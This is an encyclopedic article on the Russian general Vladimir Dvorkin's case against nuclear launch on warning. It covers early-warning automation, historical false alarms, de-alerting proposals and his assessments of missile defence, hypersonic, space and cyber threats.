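# Vladimir Dvorkin on automation, artificial intelligence and the risk of accidental nuclear war

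## Dvorkin's career and how a missile warning becomes a decision to launch

Vladimir Zinovievich Dvorkin (born 12 January 1936 in Leningrad) is a retired Russian major general and a specialist in nuclear missiles. He directed the research institute of Russia's nuclear missile forces from 1993 to 2001. In retirement he became a public critic of launch on warning, a practice those forces had long prepared for. Launch on warning means firing one's own missiles on data from satellites and radars, before the attacking warheads arrive. Dvorkin objects that a national leader would have to decide within minutes, and that the data might be wrong. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war by accident. His 2015 essay on the subject does not mention artificial intelligence, but the two topics are connected through the warning systems, in which Soviet engineers used computers to automate much of the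 work decades ago.

### Career

After graduating from a naval college in 1958, Dvorkin spent four years as a test engineer at the Soviet navy's missile range. There he took part in trials of the first Soviet nuclear missile submarines and in the first underwater launches of ballistic missiles, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Vladimir Dvorkin*. In 1962 he became a junior researcher at the Defence Ministry's 4th Central Research Institute, where he stayed for almost forty years. The institute serves the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. Mikhail Strelets's admiring biographical article *An Intellectual at the Forefront of Ensuring the Security of the Fatherland* (2023), which draws on conversations with Dvorkin, credits him and his team with the groundwork for the mathematical models that the institute used to justify weapons programmes,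 the make-up of the missile forces and the technical requirements for new missiles.

He also advised Soviet and Russian negotiators on SALT II, the INF Treaty, START I and START II. These agreements with the United States, signed between 1979 and 1993, were meant to cap or cut both sides' nuclear missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes him as a main drafter of the nuclear section of Russia's military doctrine.

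His superiors did not always take his advice. In the 1970s, as a department head, he opposed the mass deployment of the Pioner (NATO's SS-20), a medium-range missile with three warheads. He proposed a cheaper mobile missile with one warhead, to replace older missiles only as they were retired. According to Strelets, this would have kept NATO from responding by stationing accurate American missiles in Europe. Strelets takes the story from a 2019 article. *Dvorkin, Vladimir Z*, a profile from the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, lists that article among Dvorkin's own publications, so the story is probably his version of events.

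Since 2001 he has worked at IMEMO, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for world economy and international relations. The Luxembourg Forum, an international group of experts on nuclear proliferation and arms control, also lists him as chairman of its organising committee on its page *Dvorkin Vladimir*. IMEMO's undated staff page, *Vladimir Dvorkin*, lists him as a chief research fellow, and Strelets described him as still working there in early 2023.

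### Three kinds of nuclear strike

Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, describes three kinds of strategic nuclear strike that the Cold War made possible. A first strike opens the nuclear exchange. A launch-on-warning strike is "an attempt to launch one's nuclear missiles before they are destroyed". A retaliatory strike comes after the attack has landed, using the forces that survive. A country that can absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage has a second-strike capability. If both sides have this capability, neither has much to gain by striking first. Strategic stability is the arms-control term for a situation in which neither side has an incentive to strike first.

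A leader who launches on warning has only the reports of the early-warning system (the satellites and radars that detect missile launches), whereas a leader who retaliates knows that nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's territory. Dvorkin therefore considers launch on warning the riskiest of the three, the one in which a provocation, an error or a malfunction could cause a catastrophe.

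An intermediate option is launch under attack, in which a country fires after the first enemy warhead has hit but before the rest arrive. An explosion is better evidence of an attack than a radar track, but it may not be conclusive. Leonid Ryabikhin, a Russian security researcher and former air force officer, argues in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that even a warhead landing on a country's territory would not justify a massive response, since it might result from a terrorist act, a mistake or an exercise gone wrong.

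Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, writes in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010) that Russia and the United States both keep forces that could launch on warning, but that neither has adopted a doctrine committing it to do so. Ford relies here largely on the work of Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and communications through which leaders decide on and order nuclear use. By this account, the Soviet Union first showed in 1982 that it could launch an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) on warning, completed its satellite warning system by 1987, and had practiced launching sizeable forces by 1988.

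### From satellite to decision

In the sequence Dvorkin describes, satellites first detect the launch and show where the missiles came from and roughly how many there are. The Russian satellites he had in mind, the last of which failed in 2014, could not determine where the missiles were going. Radars along the country's borders then track the warheads and calculate their trajectories to establish the true scale of the attack and its targets. The leadership decides on a response only after the radar data arrive, and may choose to launch before the first warhead lands.

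Ryabikhin describes the next step, which involves the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each carries a "Cheget", the portable terminal that journalists call the nuclear briefcase, which is part of a computerised command system named Kazbek. The terminals send a code to the command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and permission to use nuclear weapons takes effect when the code arrives from at least two of the three terminals.

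Dvorkin says only that the decision must come "in a matter of minutes", but missile flight times suggest a rough timetable. An ICBM fired at Russia from the American interior is usually estimated to take about thirty minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine fairly close to the coast about ten to fifteen.

The radars do not see an ICBM at once, because they need a line of sight and the Earth is in the way. An object 1,200 kilometres up, near the top of an ICBM's path, rises above a radar's horizon only when it is within about 3,600 kilometres. From the missile fields of North Dakota to the Kola Peninsula in Russia's northwest is about 6,500 kilometres. The missile therefore covers nearly half that distance unseen by radar, which takes it ten minutes or so. (Ryabikhin writes that satellites gain "about a minute" over radars. He gives no source, and for launches from the American interior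 the figure looks much too low.)

The order has to go out early enough for the missiles to leave. Ford cites estimates that, late in the Cold War, up to 80 percent of the Soviet ICBM force could launch within three minutes of an authenticated order. The timetable below adds two minutes for passing the order down and for the missiles to clear their bases, and it assumes that the radars need a minute or two to establish a track.

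| Minutes after the attacker's launch | ICBM | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Radars have calculated the trajectories | 12 | 4 |
| Last moment to give the order | 25 | 7 |
| First warheads land | 30 | 12 |
| **Time left to decide** | **13** | **3** |

These numbers are illustrative, and they overstate the time available to decide. The thirteen minutes must also cover finding the president, connecting the other two terminals and explaining what the screens show. If the submarine-launched missile's flight time is ten minutes, the three minutes fall to one.

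The worst case for Moscow in the 1980s was the Pershing II, a mobile American missile based in West Germany. Strelets quotes Dvorkin as saying that it had a flight time of eight to ten minutes and was a colossal threat to the protected central command posts in Moscow. On the assumptions in the table, Soviet leaders would have had almost no time to decide whether to launch. Dvorkin cited this flight time to defend the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. He considered the treaty a fair exchange of quantity for quality.

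Critics of launch on warning see a high alert level, meaning that forces can launch very soon after an order, as part of the danger. But for a leader who intends to keep the option of launching on warning, missiles that launch quickly leave more time to decide. Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff officer who directed the writing of the Soviet Union's main secret work on nuclear and conventional strategy, made this point to American interviewers in the early 1990s. He told Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, that good early warning and missiles ready in seconds gave leaders time to gather "a whole quorum of decision makers", when they had once had only a minute or two.

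That is true, but a quorum has no better data than one person. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, argues in *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006) that the military has to design its procedures to favour a quick response because time is short, and that leaders have to rely entirely on the warning system because no warhead has landed yet. Either condition alone might be manageable, but together they allow an error in the data, or in someone's reading of it, to lead to a launch order.

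### Why silos made launch on warning look reasonable

The case for accepting this risk was that missile silos are fixed and the enemy knows where they are. If accurate warheads can destroy a silo, the missile inside may be lost before it can be launched, so its owner feels pressure to use it before the warheads arrive. Missiles on trucks or on submarines at sea avoid this problem because their locations change.

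Soviet land-based forces depended heavily on silos. According to Podvig's *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021), the Soviet Union kept about 1,400 of them after the SALT I agreement of 1972 froze new construction, and 580 of these were "soft", or weakly protected, shafts from the 1960s. Silo missiles were the most vulnerable if leaders waited to launch, but they were also the quickest to fire. A summary of Podvig's views on romeosquared.eu (2021) mentions gyroscopes kept spinning and command links that ran through buried wires. Ford notes that mobile missiles were slower because crews had to drive them out of garrison and set them up.

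Soviet leaders had been shown what might happen if they waited. In 1972 the General Staff took Leonid Brezhnev and other members of the government through an exercise that assumed an American first strike, and Brezhnev was visibly terrified. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that, in the computer models, the strike reduced the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength, killed 80 million citizens and destroyed 85 percent of industry.

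The large number of Soviet silos does not show that Moscow had settled on launch on warning. *In defense of silo based ICBMs* argues that having so many soft silos gave a reasonable margin for retaliation, and that Soviet planners were moving toward what Podvig calls a deep second strike, delivered after absorbing the attack. They authorised work on a mobile ICBM, the Temp-2S, as early as July 1969. The dates support Podvig, because planners in the 1970s could hardly have counted on launching ICBMs on warning if this was first demonstrated only in 1982. So does Danilevich's recollection that the General Staff thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. Dvorkin also reads the investment in mobile missiles and submarines as preparation for a guaranteed second strike, but he notes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever said it would mainly rely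 on one.

### Automation before artificial intelligence

The Soviet designers of the early-warning system wanted as little human judgment in it as possible. Ryabikhin reports that the warning satellites were originally meant to have two channels, an automatic one and a visual one in which an operator would assess the picture. The designers later removed the visual channel, arguing that highly qualified people had written the decision algorithm and tested it repeatedly, whereas an operator had less training and might be in any emotional state.

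In the resulting system, the computer raises the threat level by itself. The operator reports over a separate channel that an automatic warning has gone out, and may argue that it is an error and should go no further. Ryabikhin insists, with good reason, that the process cannot work without people, because nobody can write every natural phenomenon, provocation or unfamiliar missile into an algorithm in advance. But an operator whose only role is to object has to be willing to contradict the machine. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the opposite tendency, which is to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

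Automation went further on the command side. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that the General Staff first had to make sure that nobody could launch a weapon without authority, and then that the weapons would launch if the order came. For the second task, the Soviet Union built redundant channels that carried commands automatically and, as a last resort, a system of command missiles. After a massive nuclear hit, confirmed by seismic sensors, a command missile would take off and transmit the launch signal to the remaining weapons.

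This matches what Ryabikhin reports of Perimeter, which Western writers call the "Dead Hand". According to the Russian Defence Ministry's website, it entered service in 1986 as a backup in case an attack destroyed Kazbek and the ordinary command systems. The commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. Much else about it is rumour, including a claim that artificial intelligence software runs it, which Ryabikhin describes as unconfirmed.

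Perimeter is a system for retaliation rather than launch on warning, because it acts only after nuclear explosions. It may have reduced the pressure to launch early, since leaders can wait when they trust that their country will retaliate even if they are killed.

The evidence on people's role in the system is thin. An account on the blog site Daily Kos (2009) describes three or four duty officers in a deep bunker outside Moscow, who could launch the command missiles if every condition on a checklist was met: someone had switched the system on, contact with the leadership had ceased, and seismic and other sensors showed nuclear strikes. The source is weak, but Danilevich agrees that the system was not fully automatic. He said that the General Staff had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. When his interviewer remarked that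 someone had to push a button in the equivalent American system, he answered "Yes, that's right", but it is unclear whether he was also describing the Soviet one.

Dvorkin's closest comment is about the ordinary command system and does not mention Perimeter. In *General Vladimir Dvorkin*, an interview with the American television programme Frontline from about early 1999, he said that Russia's control over its missiles was "fully automated" and highly centralised, from the General Staff down to the launch pads. He put the probability of an unauthorised launch at 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁶, which he compared to the chance of a meteor splitting the Earth in half tomorrow.

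No one could measure a probability that small, so the figure is best read as an expression of confidence. It also covers only launches that nobody with authority has ordered. Locks and codes would not stop a launch that a president validly ordered in response to a false warning. Dvorkin treated that risk as a separate matter in the same interview, and it did not trouble him much at the time. He said no president would launch on a report of one missile, or even two or three.

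## The proposal to give up launch on warning, 2015 to 2019

Dvorkin set out his case against launch on warning in the essay *Stabilizing Decisions*, which appeared on IMEMO's website in March 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea. He argues from three premises. Computers have made errors in the warning data very rare, but nobody can rule them out. A leader who launches on warning has only minutes to find out whether the data are wrong. Leaders may be trusted to be sensible in calm times, but nobody can guarantee that they will respond reasonably under stress, in the middle of what Dvorkin calls "militaristic frenzy". He concludes that the presidents of Russia and the United States should give up launch on warning together, and should do so during the crisis rather than after it.

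Dvorkin still assumes, as he did in 1999, that no sensible leader would launch in response to a report of a few missiles. The remaining danger is a false report of a massive attack that nobody recognizes as false in time. He does not estimate how likely this is or mention any past incident, and his argument relies instead on the size of the catastrophe that would follow.

A month later, Dvorkin made the case to a wider audience in *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (Cartwright and Dvorkin 2015), published in the International New York Times. His co-author, the American general James Cartwright, had commanded US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, and now chaired a commission on nuclear risk for the disarmament group Global Zero, of which Dvorkin was a member. Cartwright and Dvorkin keep the structure of the March essay but add that, although computers had minimised mistakes,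 cyberwarfare has increased the potential for false alerts.

In the same week Dvorkin sounded much calmer about the crisis itself. He told Andrei Lipsky in *There's No Threat of a New Cuban Missile Crisis* (2015) that he could see no realistic scenario in which either NATO or Russia attacked the other, and he described the tension as a "psychosis" unrelated to either side's military security. The two positions are compatible, because a false alarm can start a war that nobody wants. But a president who shared Dvorkin's view of NATO would have good reason to disbelieve the alarm, so the risk Dvorkin describes depends on leaders fearing an attack, even if that fear is groundless.

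### The record of false alarms

Four well-known incidents give some idea of how rare errors are. On 9 November 1979, training tapes that simulated a massive Soviet strike ended up in the American computers that processed data from the warning radars. Strategic Air Command recognised the mistake from the satellite data, which showed no attack. In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch*, Podvig thinks it quite possible that the command would have decided to retaliate if the tapes had corrupted the satellite data as well. This overstates the command's role, since the decision belonged to the president. But the incident is still a problem for anyone who relies on leaders to ignore small attacks, because the tapes showed a large one.

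In June 1980 a faulty chip in American communications equipment put 2s in place of 0s in messages reporting the number of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers then noticed that the numbers made no sense and that the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, which began with a satellite. A computer signalled one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classed as a missile attack. The warning went up the chain automatically and apparently reached the General Staff. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported the alarm as false. He also reasoned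 that the Americans would not launch a surprise attack with only a handful of missiles, and he knew that the satellite system, in service for less than a year, was unreliable. Investigators later blamed software that had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

(Podvig's account implies that operators in 1983 still had the visual channel that, according to Ryabikhin, the designers removed. If they took it out later, they removed a check that had worked.)

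In January 1995, a Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula correctly detected a rocket that scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched from the site. Norway had given notice, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. The military eventually identified the rocket as harmless. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to consult his commanders, but Podvig doubts this. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed Yeltsin's claim, and there is some evidence that aides showed him the briefcase's terminal only after the event.

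Less famous cases suggest that false alarms were fairly common. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on alert, and all but one recognised it as a mistake. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The simulated attack from China set off an alarm at every higher command centre, and the warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. According to Podvig, false alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and operators knew that the system was rather unreliable overall.

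Dvorkin's claim that errors are down to a minimum is therefore doubtful for the Soviet period if it means false alarms, but more plausible if it means false alarms that survive checking. In *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, a short memo that preceded his longer article, Podvig (2005) notes that a second set of sensors exposed the error in the American case of 1979, while in similar Soviet incidents the error was caught mainly by operators who distrusted their equipment. He concludes that a false alarm may be less likely in the better American system, but that people are also less likely to question it.

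Petrov's reasoning also gives some support to Dvorkin's worry about crises. Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long period of rising tension, so they could dismiss an apparent attack that came without one. Relations were bad in the autumn of 1983, but not bad enough for Petrov to find a surprise attack credible. The same inference would be much weaker during a confrontation in which both sides had already raised their alert levels.

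Podvig nevertheless thinks that people exaggerate how close these incidents came to war. In his account, the Cheget terminals only transmit a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to send a launch order through the system. The Soviet General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leadership gave the launch order. A false alarm could have led to the preliminary command, but without explosions no missiles would have left their silos.

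Podvig's account seriously challenges the idea that Moscow relied on launch on warning, and it fits poorly with Ford's account, taken from Bruce Blair, of Soviet forces practising such launches in the 1980s. His evidence is an interview with Gennady Khromov, a former defence-industry official, and a book by Valery Yarynich, a specialist on Soviet nuclear command. Podvig acknowledges that there are virtually no documents on Soviet accidents, and that the system technically allowed leaders to launch on warning data alone. The waiting was therefore a matter of procedure, and Dvorkin's concern is that frightened people may not follow the calmer procedure.

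### What the loss of the satellites changed

Russia's last three warning satellites failed in 2014. Two had watched American territory from highly elliptical orbits, and the third had watched the oceans from geostationary orbit. Journalists asked whether Russia could still launch on warning. Dvorkin answered that the decision depended on the radar data anyway, and that new prefabricated Voronezh radars were strengthening the network along the borders.

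The April article is more pessimistic. Cartwright and Dvorkin write that radars detect a missile only ten to fifteen minutes after launch, which leaves less time to decide and makes mistaken retaliation more likely. Russian leaders would have just ten minutes to respond to a missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. American leaders could expect about twice as long.

The two articles are hard to reconcile completely. If leaders would not act before the radar data arrived, losing the satellites left them the same time between those data and the first explosion. But it took away the earlier minutes, when officers could find the president and set up a conference call, and an independent check of the kind that exposed the training tapes in 1979.

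Podvig had looked at an earlier decline of the same system and was much less worried. In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* he argues that the military has time to adjust to a slow loss of capability that it understands, and that operators who distrust a decaying system are less likely to act on a false alarm. He even opposed American help with repairs, because repairs might raise confidence in the system more than they improved it. His argument is persuasive for peacetime, but in a crisis, leaders without warning data may assume the worst. Podvig doubts, however, that having the data would make a crisis much more stable.

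Russia has since partly replaced the satellites. Hendrickx's *EKS*, a history of the new satellite system, traces it to plans announced in 1999 and a 2002 contract. The first satellite went up in November 2015 and the sixth and latest in November 2022. The status page *Early warning* lists four as possibly operational in January 2026. Four should be enough for continuous coverage of all likely launch areas, but reliable detection would probably need the full ten. The count is uncertain because in late 2025 all but one seemed to have stopped making their usual orbit corrections. This looked like failure, but radio signals and a simultaneous westward drift suggested a planned move instead.

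Ukrainian drones attacked the radar site at Armavir, in southern Russia, in May 2024 and appear to have damaged both of its radars. The status page lists them as operational, but it is not clear whether they are working again.

### Giving up the policy and taking missiles off alert

Dvorkin proposed that the two presidents first decide jointly to abandon launch on warning, and that their forces stop practising it in exercises. Nobody could verify this decision, but Dvorkin thought it would still be valuable, and he compared it to the unverified agreements of the 1990s in which the two countries stopped aiming missiles at each other. Once relations had recovered, they would lower the alert level of their forces in phases, with verification, within the framework of New START, the arms treaty then in force. Leaders would then have more time, because the missiles could no longer be launched within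 minutes.

He wanted the first stage in time for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that spring. Neither president acted on the proposal. The later stage was to have been part of New START, which expired in February 2026.

Renouncing launch on warning is a promise about how a leader will act, while the de-alerting stage limits a leader's options through physical or organisational steps that lengthen the time needed to launch. A president could make the promise and keep every missile ready to fire, or disable missiles without promising anything. De-alerting also protects against unauthorised launches, which a promise does not.

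Wright (2015), in *U.S. and Russian Generals Call for Reducing the Risk of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that the second measure follows from the first, because a country that will not launch on warning has no reason to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. In this comment for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which Common Dreams republished, he proposes that crews at American silos simply turn the safety switch that already prevents a launch while maintenance workers are inside. He also proposes that the United States do this without waiting for Russia.

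Podvig had objected to both halves of such a plan nine years before Dvorkin's essay. He argues in *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* that a political decision not to launch on warning is useful, but that leaders can reverse it in real time if the warning system reports a large attack. The agreements on aiming have the same weakness, which makes them a poor precedent for Dvorkin. Neither measure had changed how the forces operated, and both militaries kept holding exercises that included strikes on the other country. Dvorkin's proposed halt to launch-on-warning exercises partly answers this objection, since a force that never practises a launch on warning should be slower and clumsier at it.

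Podvig's better-known objection is to verified de-alerting, in which both countries remove warheads from their missiles and can check that the other has done so. In a crisis, one country might start putting its warheads back as a precaution. The other would see this and hurry to do the same, fearing that its rival could finish first and strike while its own missiles were useless. Through the inspections that had reassured them in peacetime, both sides would now see that they might be falling behind. Podvig thinks this instability could in some circumstances be worse than the danger de-alerting was meant to remove.

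The objection applies directly to the last stage of Dvorkin's plan. Podvig had an earlier version of that stage in mind, since he refers readers to *Revising Nuclear Deterrence* (2005), a report by Dvorkin and the arms-control specialist Alexei Arbatov, for details of de-alerting methods. The methods in that report are probably the "detailed methods" that Dvorkin mentions in 2015.

Reducing alert forces in phases may also be risky, because a halfway stage could strengthen the incentive to launch on warning. Podvig modelled an American surprise attack on Russia's forces as they stood in 2005 and estimated that about seven of Russia's land-based missiles would survive. If both sides had cut their alert forces to 500 warheads, only two to four would have survived, depending on which missiles Russia kept.

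His alternative is for each country to keep its whole missile force off alert most of the time and return it to alert at intervals, without letting the other know its status. An attacker could never be sure of catching the missiles disabled, and nobody would see a race to return them to alert begin. Foreign inspection would not be needed to prevent accidental launches, because the missiles could not fire while disabled.

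This is correct about accidents, but secrecy would prevent each country from learning whether the other had become safer, and the public in each from knowing whether its own military had done anything. Dvorkin, who spent years advising arms-control negotiators, would probably have found this hard to accept. He told Lipsky that he could assess "trust" only abstractly, whereas control, transparency and verification referred to specific actions and commitments.

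Wright answers the objection differently, arguing that if both countries are content to retaliate after an attack, neither needs to put its missiles back on alert in a crisis, so there is no race to do so. This argument holds only as long as both believe enough of their weapons would survive.

### Whether Russia needs the option

Dvorkin took up this point in the Carnegie Endowment's *Preserving Strategic Stability Amid U.S.-Russian Confrontation* (2019). He argues that launching ICBMs before American warheads hit them might have been reasonable in Soviet times, when most of the missiles sat in vulnerable silos. Now, he says, most of Russia's mobile ICBMs would survive any first strike, so Moscow could always retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation is enough to deter the attack.

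"Most" is a strong claim, because a Soviet document that Podvig cites estimated that about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive. In his 2006 model of a surprise attack, an average of 3.4 of 279 mobile missiles survived. The model assumes that most launchers are in their garrisons, where one warhead can destroy nine of them, and that the attacker knows where the others are. About five warheads can then cover the 40 kilometres of road that a patrolling group might have reached. Podvig warns that he built the model to compare scenarios and that it does not show that a disarming strike is possible.

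The result is very different if the attacker does not know where the launchers are. A modern American warhead can destroy a mobile launcher within about 4.4 kilometres of the explosion, so each warhead covers about 61 square kilometres. The START I treaty allowed each missile division a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres. An attacker would need about 2,000 warheads to cover one area of that size.

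Dvorkin's conclusion can hold even if most of the missiles are destroyed. The Soviet planners who expected to keep 15 percent of their launchers calculated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Russia would also disperse its launchers in a crisis, so they would be hardest to find when Dvorkin considers a false alarm most dangerous. The argument is weaker for a surprise attack in peacetime and would weaken further if an adversary learned to track moving launchers.

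In the 2019 paper, Dvorkin also writes that individual leaders are gaining power at the expense of institutions, even in democracies, and that this makes launch on warning more dangerous. He does not elaborate. An American president can order a launch alone. The Russian procedure probably involves two other officials, and Podvig is almost certain that a Soviet leader could not give the order by himself. Involving other officials offers less protection if they are afraid to disagree. In the 2015 interview, Dvorkin complained that nobody competent at the top was filtering proposals before they reached the president, but he was talking about new weapons programmes and probably did not mean launch decisions.

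### The official case and current policy

One reason governments have had for keeping the option of launch on warning is that an attacker must consider that even vulnerable missiles may be launched before its warheads arrive. The option also gives the owner of those missiles an alternative to firing first in a crisis. In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch*, Podvig quotes an American planning document of 1996, which says that the United States does not rely on launching on warning or under attack, but that the ability to do so "complicates Russian assessments of war outcomes and enhances deterrence".

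This is a reasonable argument for keeping an adversary uncertain, but it gives little reason ever to launch on warning. It also weakens the official objection to Dvorkin's first step, because an unverified promise would leave the missiles able to launch, and a cautious attacker would still have to allow for that. For the same reason, the promise would remove only part of the danger.

American policy has changed little since. Podvig cited a 2006 interview with James Cartwright, then head of Strategic Command, to show that the military still kept the ability to launch during an attack. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon again kept this ability but stated that the United States does not rely on it.

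Russia has become more explicit about launch on warning. Dvorkin noted in 2019 that it had reaffirmed the policy, although he believed that both countries still relied mainly on retaliation. Under the doctrine that Vladimir Putin approved in 2020, Russia may use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles have been launched at it or its allies. A revision in November 2024 extended this to a massive launch of other means of air and space attack, which could include aircraft and cruise missiles. The text does not require the attack to be nuclear.

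Podvig reads the new wording as a clear sign that Russia might launch on warning data alone, though he thinks Russia may have intended it to keep an attacker uncertain. He suspects that Russia still follows its old procedure of waiting for explosions, because its geography still leaves its leaders too little time to do anything else. If Russia has abandoned that procedure, he thinks the danger from false alarms is definitely greater than before.

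## Which new technologies he considered dangerous, 2016 to the present

Giving up launch on warning is safe for Russia only if enough of its missiles would survive an attack and reach their targets. A new weapon that could destroy most of them on the ground, or stop the survivors in flight, would give Moscow a reason to keep launch on warning. In his 2019 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dvorkin writes that the Russian defence establishment has worried about several new threats since the early 2000s, including precise non-nuclear missiles, hypersonic weapons, space weapons, cyberwarfare, and unmanned and robotic systems. It has also long objected to American missile defence. He argues that Moscow exaggerates the threat from missile defence, a non-nuclear first strike and space weapons. He does not say the same of cyberwarfare or of unmanned and robotic systems.

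### Missile defence

Dvorkin accepts that a dense missile defence could stop one missile, or even several, if they carried only the simplest countermeasures, but he thinks it would fail against a retaliatory strike with hundreds of warheads. His main evidence is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile shield President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, which in his view proved such protection virtually impossible. Russian missiles also carry devices that help warheads get past defences, known as penetration aids, and he considers these good enough to defeat the kind of system the United States plans to deploy.

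But those hundreds of warheads have to survive the first strike. In Podvig's model of a surprise attack, only about seven of Russia's land-based missiles survived. A defence that is useless against hundreds of warheads might do better against the few carried by seven missiles, although Russia would also have any submarines at sea.

### Non-nuclear and hypersonic strikes

In *Hypersonic Threats*, Dvorkin (2016) considered a feared American first strike, in which accurate conventional missiles alone would destroy Russia's nuclear forces, to be infeasible, even though he put the American stock at more than 4,000 air- and sea-launched cruise missiles. He relied on three Russian military experts, who had estimated how many cruise missiles it would take to reliably destroy a hardened target such as a silo or a command post. They concluded that the United States could not carry out a simultaneous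 strike on even one of the Strategic Rocket Forces' positions in European Russia.

A disarming attack would have to hit several hundred such targets across Russia. Dvorkin adds that Russia could interfere with the missiles' guidance, which would raise the number of missiles needed. The United States would also need a long time to assemble its forces and could hardly hide this, so Moscow could put its own nuclear forces on high alert.

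This last point fits badly with his warning about false alarms in a crisis, unless Russia only dispersed its mobile launchers and did not prepare to launch on warning.

Brad Roberts, an American specialist who directed a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, agrees with Dvorkin about the strike itself. In the chapter after Dvorkin's in the Luxembourg Forum's *Preventing the Erosion of Strategic Stability* (2018), Roberts argues that a first strike with sea-launched cruise missiles would require the entire American submarine fleet and more missiles than exist. All the submarines would have to approach the Russian coast unnoticed and time their launches so that the missiles reached all their targets, including moving ones, at the same time.

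In his own chapter, Dvorkin uses similar arithmetic to answer a narrower Russian objection, that the launchers at American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. He agrees that this is technically possible but sees no point in it, because it would add 20 to 40 missiles to the more than 6,000 Tomahawks that he says the United States already had on ships and submarines. That total is hard to reconcile with the 4,000 air- and sea-launched missiles he had counted two years earlier, but the addition is at most one percent of either figure.

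Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The Soviet Union began work on one, called Albatross, in 1987 in response to SDI. A ballistic missile would carry a glider to an altitude of 80 to 90 kilometres, and the glider would then turn down toward the Earth and manoeuvre around American defences. The American programmes had had little success by 2016. Both HTV-2 gliders lost control in test flights, and only one of four flights of the X-51A cruise missile fully succeeded.

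Regardless of these early failures, Dvorkin calls it absurd to think that the Pentagon would attempt a disarming strike with hypersonic weapons. He argues that Russia would still retaliate even if the Pentagon had thousands of them, and he expects their cost to keep the number low.

Some Russian experts feared that a few hypersonic missiles would be enough if they hit the command centres around Moscow. Dvorkin compares this to the Soviet fear that an American space shuttle might dive on Moscow and drop a nuclear weapon. He answers that killing the leadership would endanger the attacker too, because it would leave huge numbers of nuclear weapons without central supervision. He adds that the surviving forces would retaliate anyway. Some of the command sites can withstand nuclear strikes.

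These are good reasons to think that hypersonic weapons could not disarm Russia, but such weapons might still leave its leaders less time to decide. He suggests that a glider could stay at 40 to 60 kilometres until it was almost over its target. At an altitude of 50 kilometres, it would be hidden from a radar by the horizon until it was about 800 kilometres away, compared with 3,600 kilometres for a ballistic missile near the top of its path. At ten times the speed of sound, it would cover those 800 kilometres in about four minutes. Satellites would have detected the rocket that launched it, but for most of the flight leaders would have no radar track to check against the satellite data.

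### Space weapons

Dvorkin also judges space weapons by whether they could prevent retaliation, and he thinks they could not, because even the space-based interceptors that the United States planned under SDI but never deployed would have failed to protect American territory.

He nevertheless wanted rules for space. In the 2018 chapter he pointed out that some missile defence systems could already hit satellites in low orbit, and he proposed protocols that would prohibit strikes on satellites, except to destroy an object in real danger of falling to Earth. He considered a ban on placing weapons in space insufficient because it would not cover weapons on land, at sea or in the air that could hit satellites. A complete ban would need verification in dozens of countries, which he thought would be extremely difficult.

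Roberts is more worried. He argues that satellites are likely targets early in a conflict because losing them could decide the war, so each side has a reason to strike the other's satellites first and hard. This holds even if no space weapon can stop a retaliatory strike. Such attacks also matter for Dvorkin's argument, because an attack on warning satellites would deprive leaders of information in the middle of a crisis.

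### Cyberattacks and drones

Dvorkin took cyberattacks more seriously than any of these weapons. An attacker can use them to corrupt the information that leaders rely on, without destroying any missiles. He and Cartwright had written in 2015 that cyberwarfare made false alerts more likely. In *Nuclear Deterrence*, a Russian journal article from December 2019, Dvorkin gives the "increased vulnerability of informational systems" as a reason why military planners should pay more attention to retaliation. He would keep the early-warning system but use it mainly to monitor missile and rocket launches around the world, including accidental launches and provocations.

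The Luxembourg Forum (2019) took a similar position that June in the final declaration of a conference in Rome that Dvorkin attended. The participants thought the main danger was that states would blunder into war through human error, system error or miscalculation. They also thought new cyber technology added to this risk. The declaration is a collective text, so it is weaker evidence of Dvorkin's own view than his articles.

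Dvorkin tends to discount technologies that would have to destroy Russia's missiles or stop them in flight, and to worry about those that could mislead the people who decide whether to launch. He does not state this as a rule.

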